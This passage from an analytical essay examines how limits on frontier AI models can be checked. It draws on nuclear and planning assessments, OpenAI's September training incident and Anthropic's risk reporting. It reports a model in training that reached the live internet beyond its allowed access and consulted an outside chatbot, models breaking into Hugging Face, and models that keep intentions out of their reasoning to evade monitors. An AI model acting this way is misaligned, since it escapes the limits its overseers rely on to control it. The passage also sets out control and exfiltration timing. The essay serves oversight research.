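| Weights: secret, on listed computers | Nobody completely, because a thief leaves the original in place | Theft, a leak or publication | No |

An inspector could check the first limit fairly well. A chip of the kind used to train many recent models performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform at most 10¹⁹ and would need about 58 days at full speed to reach the limit of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company ran them for only 40 days, it cannot have exceeded the limit with those chips. But training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so passing this check is little evidence that the model won't cause harm.

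The limit on network access is more closely connected to harm, but it is harder to check. A single wrong setting among thousands can breach it, and a capable model may look for that setting.

The number of copies matters even if every copy behaves exactly as it did in tests. Suppose each copy takes 1,000 actions a day and does something harmful once in 10 million actions. Ten thousand copies would take one harmful action a day on average, and 100,000 would take ten.

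The other four limits depend on the last one, because someone who steals the weights can choose the tools, the number of copies and the users, and can train the model further. An inspector could still confirm that the original company obeyed those four limits, but this would no longer show how people were using the model.

None of the five limits covers what the model can do or what it tends to pursue, because nobody can fix those in advance. At Darlington the company could estimate the radiation from the finished reactor and compare it with the original figure, but an AI developer whose model broke a limit would have no comparable calculation to make.

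### A limit that failed during training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was working on a search task that was supposed to use only stored web pages. It gained limited access to the live internet and asked an outside chatbot for help. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

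The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. A monitor raised an alert, but the automatic stop did not work, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule for its Astra model had given staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. This was its second pause in three months. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training of other models resumed on 1 October without internet access.

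OpenAI now has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the closed network, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model produces output, the system checks that the model's job still has permission to run. If the system fails, every job stops.

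According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. This is a kind of conformity check, and it happens far more often than any check on a reactor. But the software can confirm only that a safety case exists and has been approved. The September run also had a safety case, which relied on a false assumption about the network.

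OpenAI deserves credit for stopping, since the pause was costly and the harm seems to have been small. But nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding whether it should stop or when it could restart. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, safety experts argued that the company might already have passed its own Critical threshold. OpenAI's policy at that level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The EU requires developers to have such a policy, but this particular commitment is voluntary, so it was largely up to OpenAI to judge whether it had passed the threshold.

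### A measurement close to the limit

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read a private version in which the company expressed more doubt.

In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic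 risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was true of its central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the limit. A conformity check needs the uncertainty as well as the number. If *x* is the measurement and *u* is the most by which it might be too low, an assessor can confirm compliance only when

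*x* + *u* ≤ limit

An estimate of 1.9 that might be 0.3 too low fails this check against a limit of 2, because the true value could be 2.2. At Darlington, even if the radiation estimate had been 100 times too low, the public dose would have been 120 microsieverts, well within the limit of 1,000. Anthropic cited the models it expected to build when it counted its threshold as met, five days after METR published its review.

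Outside review of this kind can expose a misleading summary or a weak argument, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did for the February report. But METR had no power to make Anthropic correct either, whereas the Canadian regulator could have refused to approve the reactor.

Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's reports, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reports.

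### When a developer can take a system back

Developers can reply that AI systems are easier to correct than buildings. If a turbine is 40 metres too tall, the owner has to take it down, but if a model misbehaves on the developer's own computers, staff can watch what it does, change it overnight or switch it off. Raj reports that OpenAI could already withdraw models from its public service before it built the new system for research jobs.

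The reply fails once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then alter them and nobody can recall them. Assessing the model as released is like the first Rochdale assessment, which covered a layout the developers did not have to build. *T* has to include whatever other people can make from the weights, and the check has to come before publication. OpenAI's researchers tried this with gpt-oss by training harmful versions themselves.

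For a model that stays on the developer's computers, the reply depends on time. Let *d* be the time it takes to notice a breach, *c* the time to decide what to do and *s* the time to stop the model. Let *h* be the time the model needs to do something irreversible. Switching it off prevents the harm only if

*d* + *c* + *s* < *h*

The 35 seconds that OpenAI advertises covers only *s*. If noticing takes 30 minutes and deciding takes another 30, the total is just over an hour. That would be fast enough to stop a model that was slowly sabotaging a month-long project, but too slow to stop someone from copying one terabyte of model weights at a gigabyte a second, which would take about 17 minutes.

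The developer can improve the odds by making *h* longer. If the outgoing connection could carry only a megabyte a second, copying the same file would take more than 11 days. Anyone with access can measure this limit, and it applies however clever the model is. It would not stop a thief from carrying away a disk, or a model from sending a short and dangerous message.

A developer also has to be able to detect when a system exceeds the assessed limits. OpenAI tests how reliably its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning is harder to monitor. The company relies mainly on closed networks and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it gains access to the outside world. Evaluators can test that behaviour, but they cannot measure it the way they measure connection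 speed. The limits that are easiest to verify therefore loosen as more people use the model.

Each update produces a new *t\**, which may no longer be the system that the assessors tested, so a model updated every month needs twelve conformity checks a year. Withdrawal can also become harder once customers such as hospitals or banks depend on a model, because switching it off may itself cause harm. A company may then hesitate even when it has noticed a breach in time.

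### Drills and records

Developers could show how well their checks work by having an outside team run unannounced drills. The team would breach a limit in a harmless way, for example by starting an unauthorised copy or opening a forbidden connection to a dummy computer, and record how long the developer took to notice and stop it. By the rule for clean records, 60 independent drills, all stopped in time, would support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. The drills would reveal slow decisions and broken switches, including the kind of fault that delayed OpenAI in September. They would be weaker evidence about a capable model, which might find a breach that nobody had thought to rehearse.

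A shared record of real breaches could list each limit in a developer's safety cases, every time a system crossed it, and how long it took someone to notice and act. If the same assumptions kept failing, regulators would know that the assessed set *T* was too narrow. Companies might hide embarrassing cases, so an outside body would need access to the logs.

It is harder to find out whether a check can change a decision. A regulator that accepts every breach of a limit may do so because the breaches are harmless or because it is unwilling to refuse. Researchers could count how often nuclear regulators and planners have demanded a new assessment or rejected a project after its design exceeded the assessed envelope. For AI, the most informative case would be one where an outside evaluator found a breach, the developer disagreed, and the developer had to stop anyway.
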